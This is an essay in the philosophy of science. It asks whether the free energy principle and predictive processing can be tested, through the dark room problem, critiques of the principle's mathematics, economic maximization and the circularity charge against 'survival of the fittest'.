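It is also unclear why a failed prediction should lead to action. A thirsty woman who predicts that she is drinking can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is less work. Defenders can say that some predictions resist revision, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". But thirsty people don't drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting. Defenders could add these exceptions to the prediction, but Sun and Firestone reply that nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, so the exceptions can't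 belong to a fixed, innate prediction. As the list of exceptions grows, it also becomes a record of what people do rather than a possible cause of their behavior.

### Optimism

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply to Klein that the predictions behind action are optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so hunger produces a prediction error that only food removes. This addresses Klein's point by separating the body's persistent expectation of being fed from the accurate forecast of hunger. Whether an agent acts on an expectation or revises it depends on its precision, roughly the confidence attached to it. They say that a hunger striker's ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the bodily ones.

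Precision gives the theorist one more term to adjust. If the striker had eaten, the theorist could have said that her bodily expectations had the higher precision. But the theorist need not infer precision from the outcome. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo experiments in which researchers changed how confidently people expected relief, and the relief changed too. The prediction could fail where researchers can set confidence first and then measure the effect, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the hunger striker.

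In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone equip the dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily expectation is then met, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. A defender can reply that people also optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes. But those predictions are optimistic only because the person wants friends and hikes, and an ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation instead. Predictive processing was supposed to replace desires with predictions, and Sun and Firestone argue that "optimism" brings the desires back under another name. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a related point in 2013 about a man who reaches for pizza because his brain falsely predicts that he is already reaching. Without an independent source of goals, it would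 be a miraculous coincidence that the man's false predictions are mostly of pleasant and useful things.

Even some sympathizers reject the optimism reply. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, point out that someone who sought out the dark room would count as "optimistic" in the same sense, because that person also expects to end up in a characteristic state. They prefer the usual psychological definition, in which optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In their own account, people know that any situation deteriorates eventually, so the room comes to seem less and less certain, and they leave, hoping another place will be safe for a while. This account needs no special prediction about dark rooms, but it applies equally to bedrooms and beaches, so it can't be used to predict who leaves which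 place, or when, until someone measures how quickly people expect each place to change.

Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out may take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. But if people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage it. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that the real prediction was "I'll drink too much, or I'll prevent it", but find it hard to see what would limit such alternatives.

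The formula for expected free energy (G) does contain an answer, because it uses two distributions: a forecast of what each action leads to, and a preference distribution. Suppose the person forecasts an 80 percent chance of getting drunk with a full wallet and 30 percent with a nearly empty one, while the preference distribution gives getting drunk a probability of 0.1. Then G is about 1.36 for the full wallet and 0.15 for the nearly empty one, so the person leaves the cash at home. But the forecast now functions as a belief and the preference distribution as a desire, so the theory avoids the problem by separating the two things it was supposed to merge.

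### Curiosity and the long run

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, explain the departure differently. Going outside may increase prediction error now but reduce it later, because the person learns how the world works. When an agent can't see the state of the world directly, expected free energy includes a term that favors actions expected to provide information. They stress that this term follows from the mathematics of planning ahead and was not added to deal with dark rooms.

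Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference*, quotes Friston and co-authors as saying that the first thing people would do in a dark room is turn on the lights. Suppose the furniture could be in any of four equally likely arrangements, and the light reveals which. Turning it on then has an expected information gain of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Looking again provides no new information, so a curious agent has a reason to leave as soon as there is more to learn elsewhere. Expected information gain also yields predictions about where people will move their eyes, so this reply is much less tailored to the dark-room problem than the reply that people don't expect to be in dark rooms.

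Explaining behavior by what people learn from it covers only part of what they do. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favorite song, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip. The listeners have little left to learn from the song, and the patient has little time to use anything learned on the trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail, and add that the free energy principle is a framework and so not itself a testable hypothesis.

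They also speak of "long temporal horizons" without saying how long. Suppose leaving raises a woman's total surprisal by 20 in the first week and lowers it by 1 in every later week. Over ten weeks, leaving raises the total by 11, so she should stay. Over thirty weeks, it lowers the total by 9, so she should go. A theorist who picks the horizon after watching her can explain either choice.

### Specifying an organism or patching a theory

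A theorist can still be justified in inferring an organism's expectations from one behavior if those expectations also restrict its other behavior. Newton's law of gravitation doesn't specify the mass of Jupiter, but an astronomer can infer that mass from the orbit of one moon. The inference is justified because the same mass then determines how the other moons must move.

The expectation of a body temperature near 37 degrees Celsius easily meets this condition. A physiologist can establish it with a thermometer, without watching anyone enter or leave a room. It predicts that people in a cold room will shiver as well as leave, and it gives them no reason to leave a warm one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) names aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as priors that natural selection could supply, and these are just as easy to check. Together, such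 expectations imply that people would stay in Sun and Firestone's fully equipped room. A theory with only bodily expectations therefore makes a testable claim, which is false if people would leave.

If the only evidence for the expectation "I don't linger in dark rooms" is that people leave dark rooms, it predicts only the behavior that suggested it. The expectation of seeing friends is an intermediate case. A psychologist might estimate its strength from how a man spends his weekends, then predict how long he would stay in the room. The explanation would become ad hoc if he stayed for a month and the psychologist then attributed a strong expectation of solitude to him.

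Van de Cruys and colleagues claim to meet something close to this standard. Once a theorist has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, they write, "everything else must follow" from minimizing long-term prediction error. That claim would be bold and testable if someone had written down the organism's expectations in advance. Their own examples don't meet the standard. In their letter, they explain the hunger striker's precision after the strike has begun, and they don't say which observation would count against the explanation.

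Theories of behavior can also be tested against evidence about the brain. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that a theory can fit behavior exactly and still be wrong about the mechanism, and suggests looking at what brains have the time and wiring to do. He imagines opening the front door to find an elephant in the living room. In predictive processing, only errors travel up the brain's hierarchy. If the error signal indicates only that a guess was wrong, the brain needs many guesses before it reaches "elephant". If the signal is detailed enough to correct the guess at once, it already contains enough information to describe the elephant, and sending a prediction down first only adds traffic. Klein thinks the extra time or traffic is sometimes worthwhile, in motor control for instance. Measurements of speed and capacity could therefore count against a predictive account of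 motivation even if it matched everything people do.

### Bacteria, brains and thermostats

The dark room problem concerns expectations that theorists add to the principle. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asks what the principle implies without them. He takes its premise to be roughly that a thing keeps its body intact and its internal conditions stable, which is true of both bacteria and people. Whatever follows from that premise must also be true of both, so it can't include anything that human brains do and bacteria don't.

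Byrnes tests claims that the principle implies organisms do X by looking for a very simple thing that maintains itself without doing X. In the 2012 conversation, for example, Friston says the principle implies that adaptive agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference. But a cell with no sensors could stay intact in a sea of constant saltiness by pumping out salt at a fixed rate. A defender can say that the cell's internal salt level "infers" the saltiness of the sea, but then "inference" no longer distinguishes an animal with eyes from a cell with a pump.

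Byrnes makes a similar complaint about the word "prediction". A weather-forecasting supercomputer produces a signal that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat connected to a heater "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it keeps the temperature constant. Using one word for both hides the fact that the human cortex, unlike the thermostat, can build explicit models and consult them when planning.

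He also proposes a quiz about thermostats. One question is what happens when two of them control one heater that runs only when both call for heat. If one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 21, the room settles near 18, because the first stops calling for heat above that temperature. If either thermostat can start the heater, the room settles near 21. Anyone can work this out by thinking about switches and heat. Someone who wants to know what temperature the system "expects" has to do the same work first and then call the answer the system's expectation. The expectation here only restates a result from ordinary control theory.

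Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, responds that engineers designed the thermostat to be easy to understand, and that control theory gives a much less complete picture of brains and trained neural networks. He values the principle for its generality, which supplies common terms for very different agents. He cites DishBrain as a case where it helped. In that experiment, Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of *Pong* and, drawing on active inference, gave the cultures structured feedback about their play. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, an effect not seen in control conditions.

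DishBrain is good evidence that active inference can suggest experiments. It doesn't answer Byrnes's logical point, because the cultures might have failed to learn and the principle would still have applied to them, as it applies to bacteria. The experiment must therefore have tested something more specific than the principle. Leventov largely agrees. He treats active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with added assumptions about where beliefs about the future come from and why a system acts on them. He also accepts the criticism that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the principle to the theory.

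Byrnes's argument proves less than his title suggests, however. A principle that is true of everything can still help to explain something particular when combined with particular facts. Conservation of energy holds for everything, but a biologist who measures how much energy a hummingbird burns can use it to work out how much nectar the bird needs to keep its weight. Byrnes accepts this for physics. He notes that anyone who tries to prove that a drifting molecule keeps its angular momentum without using Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, will more or less reprove the theorem. His case against the free energy principle therefore depends on a further claim, which a single good example would refute. He says he has yet to see a statement about how the brain computes that becomes easier to understand with the principle.

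### The same charge against reward

Friston and colleagues call theories of reward circular because they define value by the behavior it should explain. They add that it would be hard to specify a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. They base their claim that active inference avoids this circularity on a hierarchy in which each level optimizes the one below. Neural activity adjusts within moments, connections between neurons change with learning, and natural selection chooses among whole models over generations. Every level increases the same quantity, the evidence for the model, which is how probable the model makes the organism's sensations.

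A reward theorist can give the same explanation. People enjoy sugar because ancestors who enjoyed it found more energy and left more descendants. Natural selection explains the reward function just as it explains the prior, so the hierarchy gives neither theory an advantage.

The hierarchy also has to end somewhere. If it ends with natural selection, the choice of priors is still free, only one level up, until a biologist works them out from ancestral environments. If it ends with evidence alone, the cave beetle's model is favored again, because a person sitting in the dark with that model would have better evidence for it than people in meadows have for theirs.

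Friston and colleagues name one prior that is specific enough to test. In a simulated visual search, their agent expects to look wherever looking will most reduce its uncertainty, and it uses this expectation to direct its eyes. The prior stays the same for every eye movement, so if people kept staring at a blank corner without examining an informative part of the picture, that would be evidence against it as an account of human vision.

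The desire to reduce uncertainty doesn't explain why someone reads this paper instead of another equally informative one, or stops reading to have lunch. To explain such choices, the theorist has to build the goal into the model. The modelers of the underpowered car wrote its parking place into the prior, and an engineer working with rewards would have assigned the reward to that same place.

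## The view that an untestable principle can still guide research

Defenders of the free energy principle often agree with its critics that no observation could refute it. They add that scientists also need principles for building theories, and that only the theories have to be testable. Some economists similarly defend the assumption that people maximize something. This argument is a good reason not to reject a principle merely because nobody can test it, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer one untestable principle to another.

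### A principle and the theories built with it

Woodlice, small crustaceans that dry out easily, gather in the shade. In the interview *Of woodlice and men*, Friston (2018) treats this as an example of self-organization. Most of them occupy a small part of the space open to them, so the distribution of their positions has low entropy. The free energy principle describes this pattern without specifying how woodlice produce it. They might detect shade and walk toward it, or they might wander at random and slow down in the dark. A biologist could film them to see whether they turn toward the shade or only change speed. The film could refute either hypothesis, but the principle is compatible with both.

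Friston separates the principle from theories of the brain in the same way. He says the principle, like Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, cannot be falsified, and one can only ask whether measurable systems conform to it. Predictive coding is a process theory, so evidence can count against it. Friston thinks evidence already counts against some other process theories, such as the idea that the brain represents probabilities by drawing random samples. He also mentions a prediction by the neuroscientist Stewart Shipp, then unconfirmed, that no principal cell in the cortex sends messages up and down the hierarchy at the same time. Finding many cells that do would be evidence against this version of predictive coding.

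Friston therefore considers it a "category error" to ask whether a framework is falsifiable. He prefers to compare the evidence for competing hypotheses. But that comparison can't support the principle either. Suppose a brain recording has a probability of 0.6 under predictive coding and 0.2 under a rival theory. The recording favors predictive coding by three to one, but if both theories conform to the free energy principle, it is not evidence for or against the principle.

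Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, notes that failures of predictive coding don't count against the free energy principle, because deriving predictive coding from the principle also requires assumptions about the brain. For the same reason, the successes of predictive coding aren't evidence that the principle is true. Defenders can still cite them as evidence that it is useful if it helped someone find or improve the theory.

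### What "as if" commits a theorist to

Ramstead and colleagues present the principle as a method for building models. It applies to a system with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states between inside and outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. If the system tends to return to its usual states, its internal states drift toward lower surprisal, apart from random disturbances. Ramstead and colleagues then stipulate that the beliefs they ascribe to the system match the exact Bayesian ones. This makes the divergence between the two zero and free energy equal to surprisal, so the internal states also drift toward lower free energy.

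For example, random knocks keep a marble moving around the bottom of a bowl. If its position x follows a bell curve, its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, in suitable units, and the marble drifts back at a speed proportional to its distance from the center. Adding zero to the surprisal doesn't change the slope, so the free-energy equation predicts the same drift. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the step looks vacuous. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) describes their mathematics as formalizing the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average".

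The claimed benefit is practical. A modeler who can't see inside a system proposes a generative model, works out how the system would behave if it drew inferences from that model, and compares the result with what happens at the system's boundary. This may be easier than describing every interaction between the system and its surroundings. The proposed model may fit badly, so the method does produce claims that can fail. But whether they fail depends on the generative model, and treating the system "as if" it drew inferences adds nothing to their predictions.

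In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston says that he means "as if" more strictly than people who use the phrase to signal a simplification. At the scale that interests an astronomer, the moon moves exactly as a featureless sphere would, although its craters matter to anyone planning to land there. Friston holds that inference likewise describes the activity of large groups of neurons exactly, at a suitable scale.

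Economists know a different "as if" argument, which comes from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). In a passage quoted by the magazine Evonomics, Friedman imagines an expert billiard player who shoots as if he could rapidly calculate his shots from the laws of mechanics. Nobody thinks the player really does this, but Friedman is confident in the hypothesis because people who couldn't reach essentially the same result wouldn't be expert players.

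The free-energy argument has a similar structure, since things that don't keep to their characteristic states don't last long enough for anyone to study them. But Friedman's hypothesis makes predictions. A tester can identify experts by their tournament records, set up a new shot, and calculate the angle that would pocket the ball. If the experts keep choosing other angles and missing, they aren't playing as if they knew the formulas. Friston's exact equivalence excludes no shot until someone specifies the player's generative model. Friedman's defense can therefore support a particular free-energy model that predicts well, even if it is unrealistic about what neurons compute, but it doesn't support the general principle.

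### Something that everyone maximizes

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that no evidence could refute the assumption of maximization, and restated the case in *Principles of economics* (1992, reposted in 2013). His argument depends on the logical form of the assumption. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. A claim that something exists, such as the earlier one about a golden planet, can be proved by one example but not refuted by any number of failed searches. Boland thinks economists combine the two forms when they assume that for every decision-maker, there is something that he or she maximizes. Checking any number of people won't prove this assumption. Showing that a shopkeeper isn't maximizing profit won't refute it either, because she may be maximizing leisure, prestige or something nobody has thought of.

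Boland concludes that the assumption is not a tautology, since it may be false, but that no criticism of it will ever succeed. He doesn't count this in its favor. He says the trouble is that economists treat the assumption as a metaphysical statement.

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, found a gap in the argument. They consider the claim that everyone raised outside a clinic was exposed, in the first year of life, to some air pollutant that makes every exposed infant completely bald by the age of twenty-five. This claim also has the form "for every person there is some thing", and the list of possible pollutants may be endless, but any thirty-year-old with hair who was raised outside a clinic would refute it.

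The baldness claim can fail because every candidate pollutant would have the same visible effect. Boland's conclusion therefore depends on what "something" covers. If it covers indicator utilities, which reward whatever a person does, the candidates share no consequence and he is right. If it covers only fixed rankings of the available goods, all the candidates might rule out certain combinations of choices. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that such restrictions exist but still consider the hypothesis unfalsifiable, because they think an observer can never establish from a person's choices that the person has violated them.

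Boland advises critics to examine what an explanation by maximization requires. For example, people must have a sufficiently free range of options and some way of learning about them. A woman with one bus route to work may be maximizing something, but maximization doesn't explain why she takes that bus. Critics can therefore question whether the general assumption applies to a particular case without disputing the assumption itself.

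### A standard for theories of the mind

Hohwy gives the free energy principle a more active role than either economist gives maximization. He regards it as conceptual analysis worked out with mathematics. On this analysis, to exist as an organism is to keep returning to a limited range of states. If a system usually occupies states 17 to 21, finding it in state 87 would be surprising, so the system must avoid such surprises to continue existing. Critics can dispute this analysis of existence or find errors in the mathematics, but in Hohwy's view they can't ask for experimental evidence.

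He proposes using the principle to decide which process theories are worth pursuing. Philosophical analyses sometimes serve this purpose already. For example, if acting freely means acting on one's own beliefs and desires, even when those beliefs and desires have causes, then an experiment based on the assumption that free actions have no causes isn't about free will.

Hohwy wants theories of the mind to explain how a system can be wrong. Suppose an animal that has always reacted to dogs in a certain way one day reacts to a sheep in the same way. We would like to say that it mistook the sheep for a dog, but its concept may have been "dog or sheep" all along, in which case it made no mistake. Describing what causes the reaction doesn't settle which is true. Hohwy answers that the exact Bayesian belief sets the standard for correct belief. Minimizing free energy brings the animal's beliefs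 closer to that standard over time, but its beliefs at any moment may still fall short.

This defines a mistake once the animal's model is settled. Suppose the animal sees a woolly shape at dusk and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being a dog, when the exact probability under its model is 0.2. The divergence is about 1.15, so the animal is wrong. Under a different model, in which the exact probability is also 0.9, the divergence is zero and the animal is right. Hohwy restricts the choice of model by tying it to the states the system tends to visit, but he leaves open whether the principle excludes concepts like "dog or sheep". If it doesn't, the original problem remains.

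A standard must also reject some theories. Hohwy says that a theory in which the brain builds up perception from the incoming signal alone, without comparing it with predictions, would probably not conform to the principle. But Ramstead and colleagues say that any object with the right kind of boundary can be modeled as if it were inferring the structure of its environment. A brain that worked from the incoming signal alone could have such a boundary, and would then conform too. To exclude that theory, Hohwy needs the stronger requirement that the brain actually carry out the inference. Neuroscientists could test whether brains meet that requirement, but it goes beyond the "as if" principle.

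### True everywhere or nowhere

In 2015 Hohwy defended the principle's ambition by comparing it with the theory of evolution. Evolution couldn't explain just 70 percent of life while a deity accounted for the rest. If biologists proved that it couldn't account for the eight eyes of most spiders, he suggested, people would doubt it everywhere else too. He thought that the free energy principle, if true of anything, was likewise true of every organism and every part of the mind.

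Hohwy's reason was that one good explanation makes another less probable. Suppose that on any given night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a possum tears down your power line and a 1 in 100 chance that the whole neighborhood loses power. If your lights go out, the probability that a possum did it is about 9 percent. If you then see that the whole street is dark, it falls back to 0.1 percent. Hohwy argued that two independent explanations of something as basic as survival would be an even greater coincidence than a possum and a neighborhood outage on the same night.

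But possums and blackouts are competing explanations because both are rare and either would be enough. Biological processes are often common and work together. Natural selection explains many traits and random drift in gene frequencies explains others, and biologists didn't abandon selection when they discovered drift. Free-energy minimization could likewise explain how people move their eyes without explaining why they write poetry.

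By 2020 Hohwy had moved away from comparing the free energy principle to evolution by natural selection. He now says that evidence could have refuted natural selection and that a great deal of evidence supports it, whereas no evidence could undermine the free energy principle. This is more consistent with the rest of his account, but a principle that needs no tests can't gain credibility as a universal empirical theory does, by surviving tests in many places.

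Friston and Klaas Stephan wrote in 2007 that selection favors systems with lower free energy. Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, mind, agency*, object that proponents have not convincingly explained how minimizing free energy relates to fitness. They consider this perhaps the greatest problem for the claim that the free-energy principle unifies the sciences of life and mind.

Pacific salmon show why the relation between free energy and fitness isn't obvious. They leave the ocean, stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. A salmon that stayed at sea might keep its body in its usual condition for longer, but would leave no offspring. A free-energy model can account for the migration by assuming that salmon expect to migrate, so staying at sea would surprise them. But salmon have that expectation because ancestors that migrated left more descendants. A biologist has to work out which behavior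 is fittest before knowing which expectation to put in the model, so free energy can't explain why selection favored the migration.

### Whether the mathematics applies to brains

Even a theorem that no observation can refute may fail to apply to anything interesting. One problem is that the principle has been stated in two directions. In the published abstract of *First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018), the principle is that systems that minimize free energy resist disintegration. In the preprint, it is the converse, that systems that resist disintegration must minimize free energy. Defenders need the second version if the principle is to cover everything that survives.

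The two versions aren't equivalent. Free energy is never below surprisal, so low free energy guarantees low surprisal, but low surprisal doesn't guarantee low free energy. An animal in familiar surroundings might have an average surprisal of 0.1 while its beliefs about what causes its sensations diverge from the exact ones by 2. Its free energy is then 2.1, even though its sensations are unsurprising. Colombo and Wright reconstruct the case for the principle as a five-step argument, and note that it is valid only if minimizing free energy is necessary, not just sufficient, for keeping sensations predictable. Ramstead and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that the divergence is zero. The animal then has accurate beliefs by definition, so its survival isn't evidence that it perceives well.

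The derivation also applies only to systems that meet three conditions listed by Beren Millidge. The system must have a steady state and a Markov blanket, and its rate of change must depend only on its present state plus noise that follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next. A brain could fail any of these conditions, and strictly speaking it has no steady state, because animals age and die. Millidge thinks that failing one would effectively falsify much of the literature that applies the principle to brains, even though the theorem would still hold.

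In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai examined the original derivation. They found that different papers defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways and that key steps needed unstated assumptions. They also constructed counterexamples to the central lemma as originally written. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the critique concerned an early formulation. They restated the argument with particular attention to circulating flows that link different parts of a system and to the difference between exact and approximate inference.

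In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied the simplest systems to which the principle might apply, in which every influence is linear. They found that the required blanket and restrictions on circulating flows occur together only in a very narrow range of cases. Those cases lack the asymmetry between perception and action that is normal in living things. For example, a hiker sees a mountain but hardly affects it.

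A physical barrier isn't enough to make a Markov blanket. Suppose the weather affects a room's temperature only by warming or cooling its wall, and nothing flows back from the room to the wall or from the wall to the weather. Compare two rooms whose walls are currently equally warm. If one room is warmer, its wall was probably warmer a while ago and has been cooling, which suggests colder weather outside. The room's temperature therefore carries information about the weather that the wall's current temperature doesn't. In a linear model with equal rates and equal noise, the correlation between room and weather, given the wall's current temperature, is about −0.04. It disappears if every influence is matched by an equal one in the opposite direction.

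Aguilera and colleagues also found that the derivation treats the change in a system's average state as the average of the changes in its states. The two can differ because systems with the same boundary state may have different histories. They concluded that the principle, as it stood, didn't straightforwardly apply even to their simple systems.

Conor Heins and Da Costa responded by working out when a pattern of physical influences produces a Markov blanket in systems whose steady state is a bell curve. Other proponents have reformulated the principle in terms of whole paths. In this version, surprisal measures how far a path departs from the expected one, and the system still needs a boundary but no longer needs a steady state.

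Defenders can also say that the conditions need to hold only approximately. Astronomers treat planets as points with little loss of accuracy, and the correlation of −0.04 in the room might be similarly harmless. But astronomers can calculate the error their simplification causes, and Millidge points out that nobody knows how well the free energy principle holds when its conditions are slightly violated. Mathematicians could work out how large a violation is acceptable, and experimenters could then measure whether brains stay within that limit.

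### When to give up a framework

Sun and Firestone call the "category error" reply "a little too clever". They grant that a framework isn't a testable hypothesis, but ask which mental phenomena it is useful for. They note that reinforcement isn't a hypothesis either, but the behaviorists' thesis that reinforcement accounts for everything people do could be false and turned out to be. They also ask why anyone should choose this framework, since there are many unfalsifiable ways to redescribe the mind. Skinner at least had a reason for his choice, because he thought inner mental states were unscientific.

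Free-energy theorists give reasons for using the principle, and some of those reasons could turn out to be bad. Hohwy recommends it because it explains how a system can make mistakes. He admits that another principle might explain this too, though he knows of none developed in comparable depth. Ramstead and colleagues recommend it because it makes complicated systems easier to model. To test that claim, one team could use the principle to model recordings from living neurons while another used standard methods with the same number of adjustable parameters, and both could then predict recordings they hadn't seen. If the free-energy team's predictions were less accurate in one such test, that would be weak evidence against the principle's usefulness, since the team might have chosen a poor generative model. Repeatedly worse predictions for many kinds of system would be a good reason to stop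 using the principle.

Successes are harder to assess. Friston said in 2018 that predictive coding had no serious rival, and that scientists could compare the evidence once one appeared. If the evidence then favored the rival, someone might show that the rival minimizes free energy too. The principle would survive, but a derivation produced after the experiments wouldn't show that the principle had guided the research. To show that it had, researchers who used the principle would have to reach the better theory sooner, or with less data, than those who ignored it.

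## How the circularity charge against "survival of the fittest" was answered

Natural selection faced the charge of circularity long before the free energy principle did. The usual reply is that "fittest" refers to expected rather than realized fitness. The fitter of two organisms can then leave fewer offspring, but this doesn't by itself make "the fittest survive" testable.

### From a textbook definition to Popper's recantation

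Sinnott, Dunn and Dobzhansky's 1958 genetics textbook described the "fittest" as simply whoever produces the most children and grandchildren. According to *The tautology problem* (2009), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, they wanted to stop propagandists from misusing the phrase for political ends. In 1959, Michael Lerner pointed out that this definition makes it circular to explain evolution by saying that the fittest leave the most offspring. The lawyer Norman Macbeth turned this into an attack on Darwin in 1971, and the journalist Tom Bethell repeated it in *Harper's* in 1976. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 3* (2009), the argument then spread to creationist books and websites.

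Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of science, gave the critics their best quotation when he wrote in 1974 that Darwinism is "not a testable scientific theory but a metaphysical research programme". Isaak (2005) points out in *Index to Creationist Claims* that Popper meant only natural selection, not evolution as a whole.

Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, sets out Popper's reasons. Suppose explorers found exactly three species of bacteria on Mars. Darwinians would keep their theory and conclude that only these three forms were well enough adjusted to survive. They would reason the same way if there were one species or none. Popper also thought that biologists could hardly judge whether a species is adapted except by seeing whether it survives, which made the theory "almost tautological". He still valued it as a guide to research,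 for example on how bacteria adapt to penicillin.

Popper recanted in 1978. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reproduces a passage in which he says he has changed his mind about the theory's "testability and logical status". Dolbeault argues that he changed it very little. Popper had separated natural selection from sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it wins mates, as a peacock's tail does. He now considered natural selection in this narrow sense testable, but thought that cases of sexual selection had refuted it as a complete explanation of evolution. He still thought the broad theory, which includes sexual selection and is the one biologists hold, was hard to test, so his recantation doesn't answer the charge of circularity.

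### A disposition to leave offspring

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may outlast a sturdy one if only the sturdy one is hit with a hammer. On this view, called the propensity interpretation, an organism's fitness is its probabilistic tendency to leave offspring in a given environment.

Philosophers usually argue for this view with identical twins that have the same genes and bodies and live in the same place. Lightning kills one before it has any offspring, and the other has several. If the twins were equally fit, the example shows, as the crushed beetle does, that fitness is not the same as reproductive success. In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2019) traces the example to Michael Scriven, whose 1959 version used a bomb or a falling tree instead of lightning, and counts Mills and Beatty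 among the many philosophers who have used it since.

Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, quote the principle that Brandon thought all general explanations by natural selection presuppose: if a is better adapted than b in environment E, then a will probably have more offspring like itself in E than b will. On this principle, dark moths became common in sooty woods because they were better adapted to those woods than pale moths and so probably left more offspring, which inherited their color. Mills and Beatty extend the reasoning from single organisms to types by defining the fitness of a trait as the average fitness of the organisms that have it.

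The word "probably" matters less in larger populations. Suppose a dark moth has a 60 percent chance of living to breed and a pale one 40 percent. With one of each, the chance that only the pale moth lives to breed is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. With 200 of each, the chance that more pale moths than dark ones live to breed is well under 1 in 10,000.

One objection is that a disposition to leave offspring explains offspring no better than a sleep-inducing power explains sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that magnetism and fragility are also defined by their effects, yet they explain things because they rest on the molecular structure of magnets and glass. This reply works only to the extent that someone can say what the disposition rests on. Saying that dark moths tended to leave more offspring rules out luck as the reason they spread. Saying that birds overlook dark moths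 on sooty bark also explains where the tendency came from. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, makes this requirement part of the definition by defining fitness as a probabilistic ability based on heritable physical traits.

Kenneth Waters objected in 1986 that the propensity interpretation doesn't rescue "survival of the fittest". Under the new definition, "the fittest survive" means roughly that organisms with a stronger tendency to leave offspring will probably leave more. This is like saying that a coin biased toward heads will probably land heads. A thousand tosses can show whether a given coin has that bias. But if the coin keeps landing tails, we conclude that it wasn't biased toward heads, not that the statement about biased coins is false.

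Waters did not think that this harmed Darwin's theory, because in his view the slogan is not part of the theory, though the critics had assumed it was the whole of it. The theory includes the claim that some organisms are fitter than others, and biologists infer greater reproductive success from greater fitness without needing to turn that inference into a law. Defenders of the principle answered that biologists use it to explain and discover things, and that it unifies explanations of very different species. That may be true, but it shows only that the principle is useful, and Waters's objection was about whether it can be tested.

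### Design problems and the fitness of traits

If biologists could learn about fitness only by counting offspring, they would be using one count to explain another. An older idea, ecological fitness, allows other evidence. It defines one organism as fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" of its environment, such as keeping warm or hiding from birds. Stephen Jay Gould relied on this idea when he answered Bethell in 1976. He wrote that some traits are better designs for a new environment by an engineer's criterion, and that "it got colder before the woolly mammoth evolved its shaggy coat". An engineer could measure how much heat escapes through a piece of fur without knowing how many calves the mammoth had.

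Turning the idea into a general definition is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an environment may pose more design problems than anyone could list, and that biologists have no scale for comparing success at different ones. If one mammoth has thicker fur and another has stronger legs, the obvious way to decide which is fitter overall is to ask which will leave more descendants, and that makes the definition circular again.

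Matthen and Ariew (2002) separate the everyday notion of fitness from "predictive fitness", the number that population geneticists use to project how common a trait will become. They hold that predictive fitness measures evolutionary change without causing it, just as the expected return on an investment doesn't cause the investment to grow. *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) treats fitness as both a description of how organisms relate to their environment and a mathematical predictor. A test of natural selection needs both, because a biologist has to examine a trait such as fur or wings and derive a prediction about numbers from it before counting.

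Ecological fitness is especially useful when a prediction fails. Suppose past counts suggest that type A leaves seven offspring for every three of type B, but in the next generation each type leaves five. A may be fitter and have had bad luck, which biologists call drift, or the types may be equally fit and the earlier counts a fluke. An even split of ten offspring has a probability of about 0.10 if the true ratio is seven to three, and 0.25 if it is one to one, so this generation is only weak evidence that they are equally fit. The biologist could look at earlier counts, but drift might have affected those too. Drift matters less in larger populations, but it still occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that biologists can escape this regress only if they can learn about fitness differences from something other than past counts, for instance by measuring what A does better than B.

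Sober thinks the twins example goes wrong by assigning a fitness to a single organism. If one twin was standing slightly closer to the lightning, its chance of surviving may have been lower, and evolutionary theory doesn't settle whether the two were in the same environment. Biologists also can't normally measure a single organism's fitness, because it lives only once, and inferring its fitness from that one life is like inferring a coin's bias from one toss.

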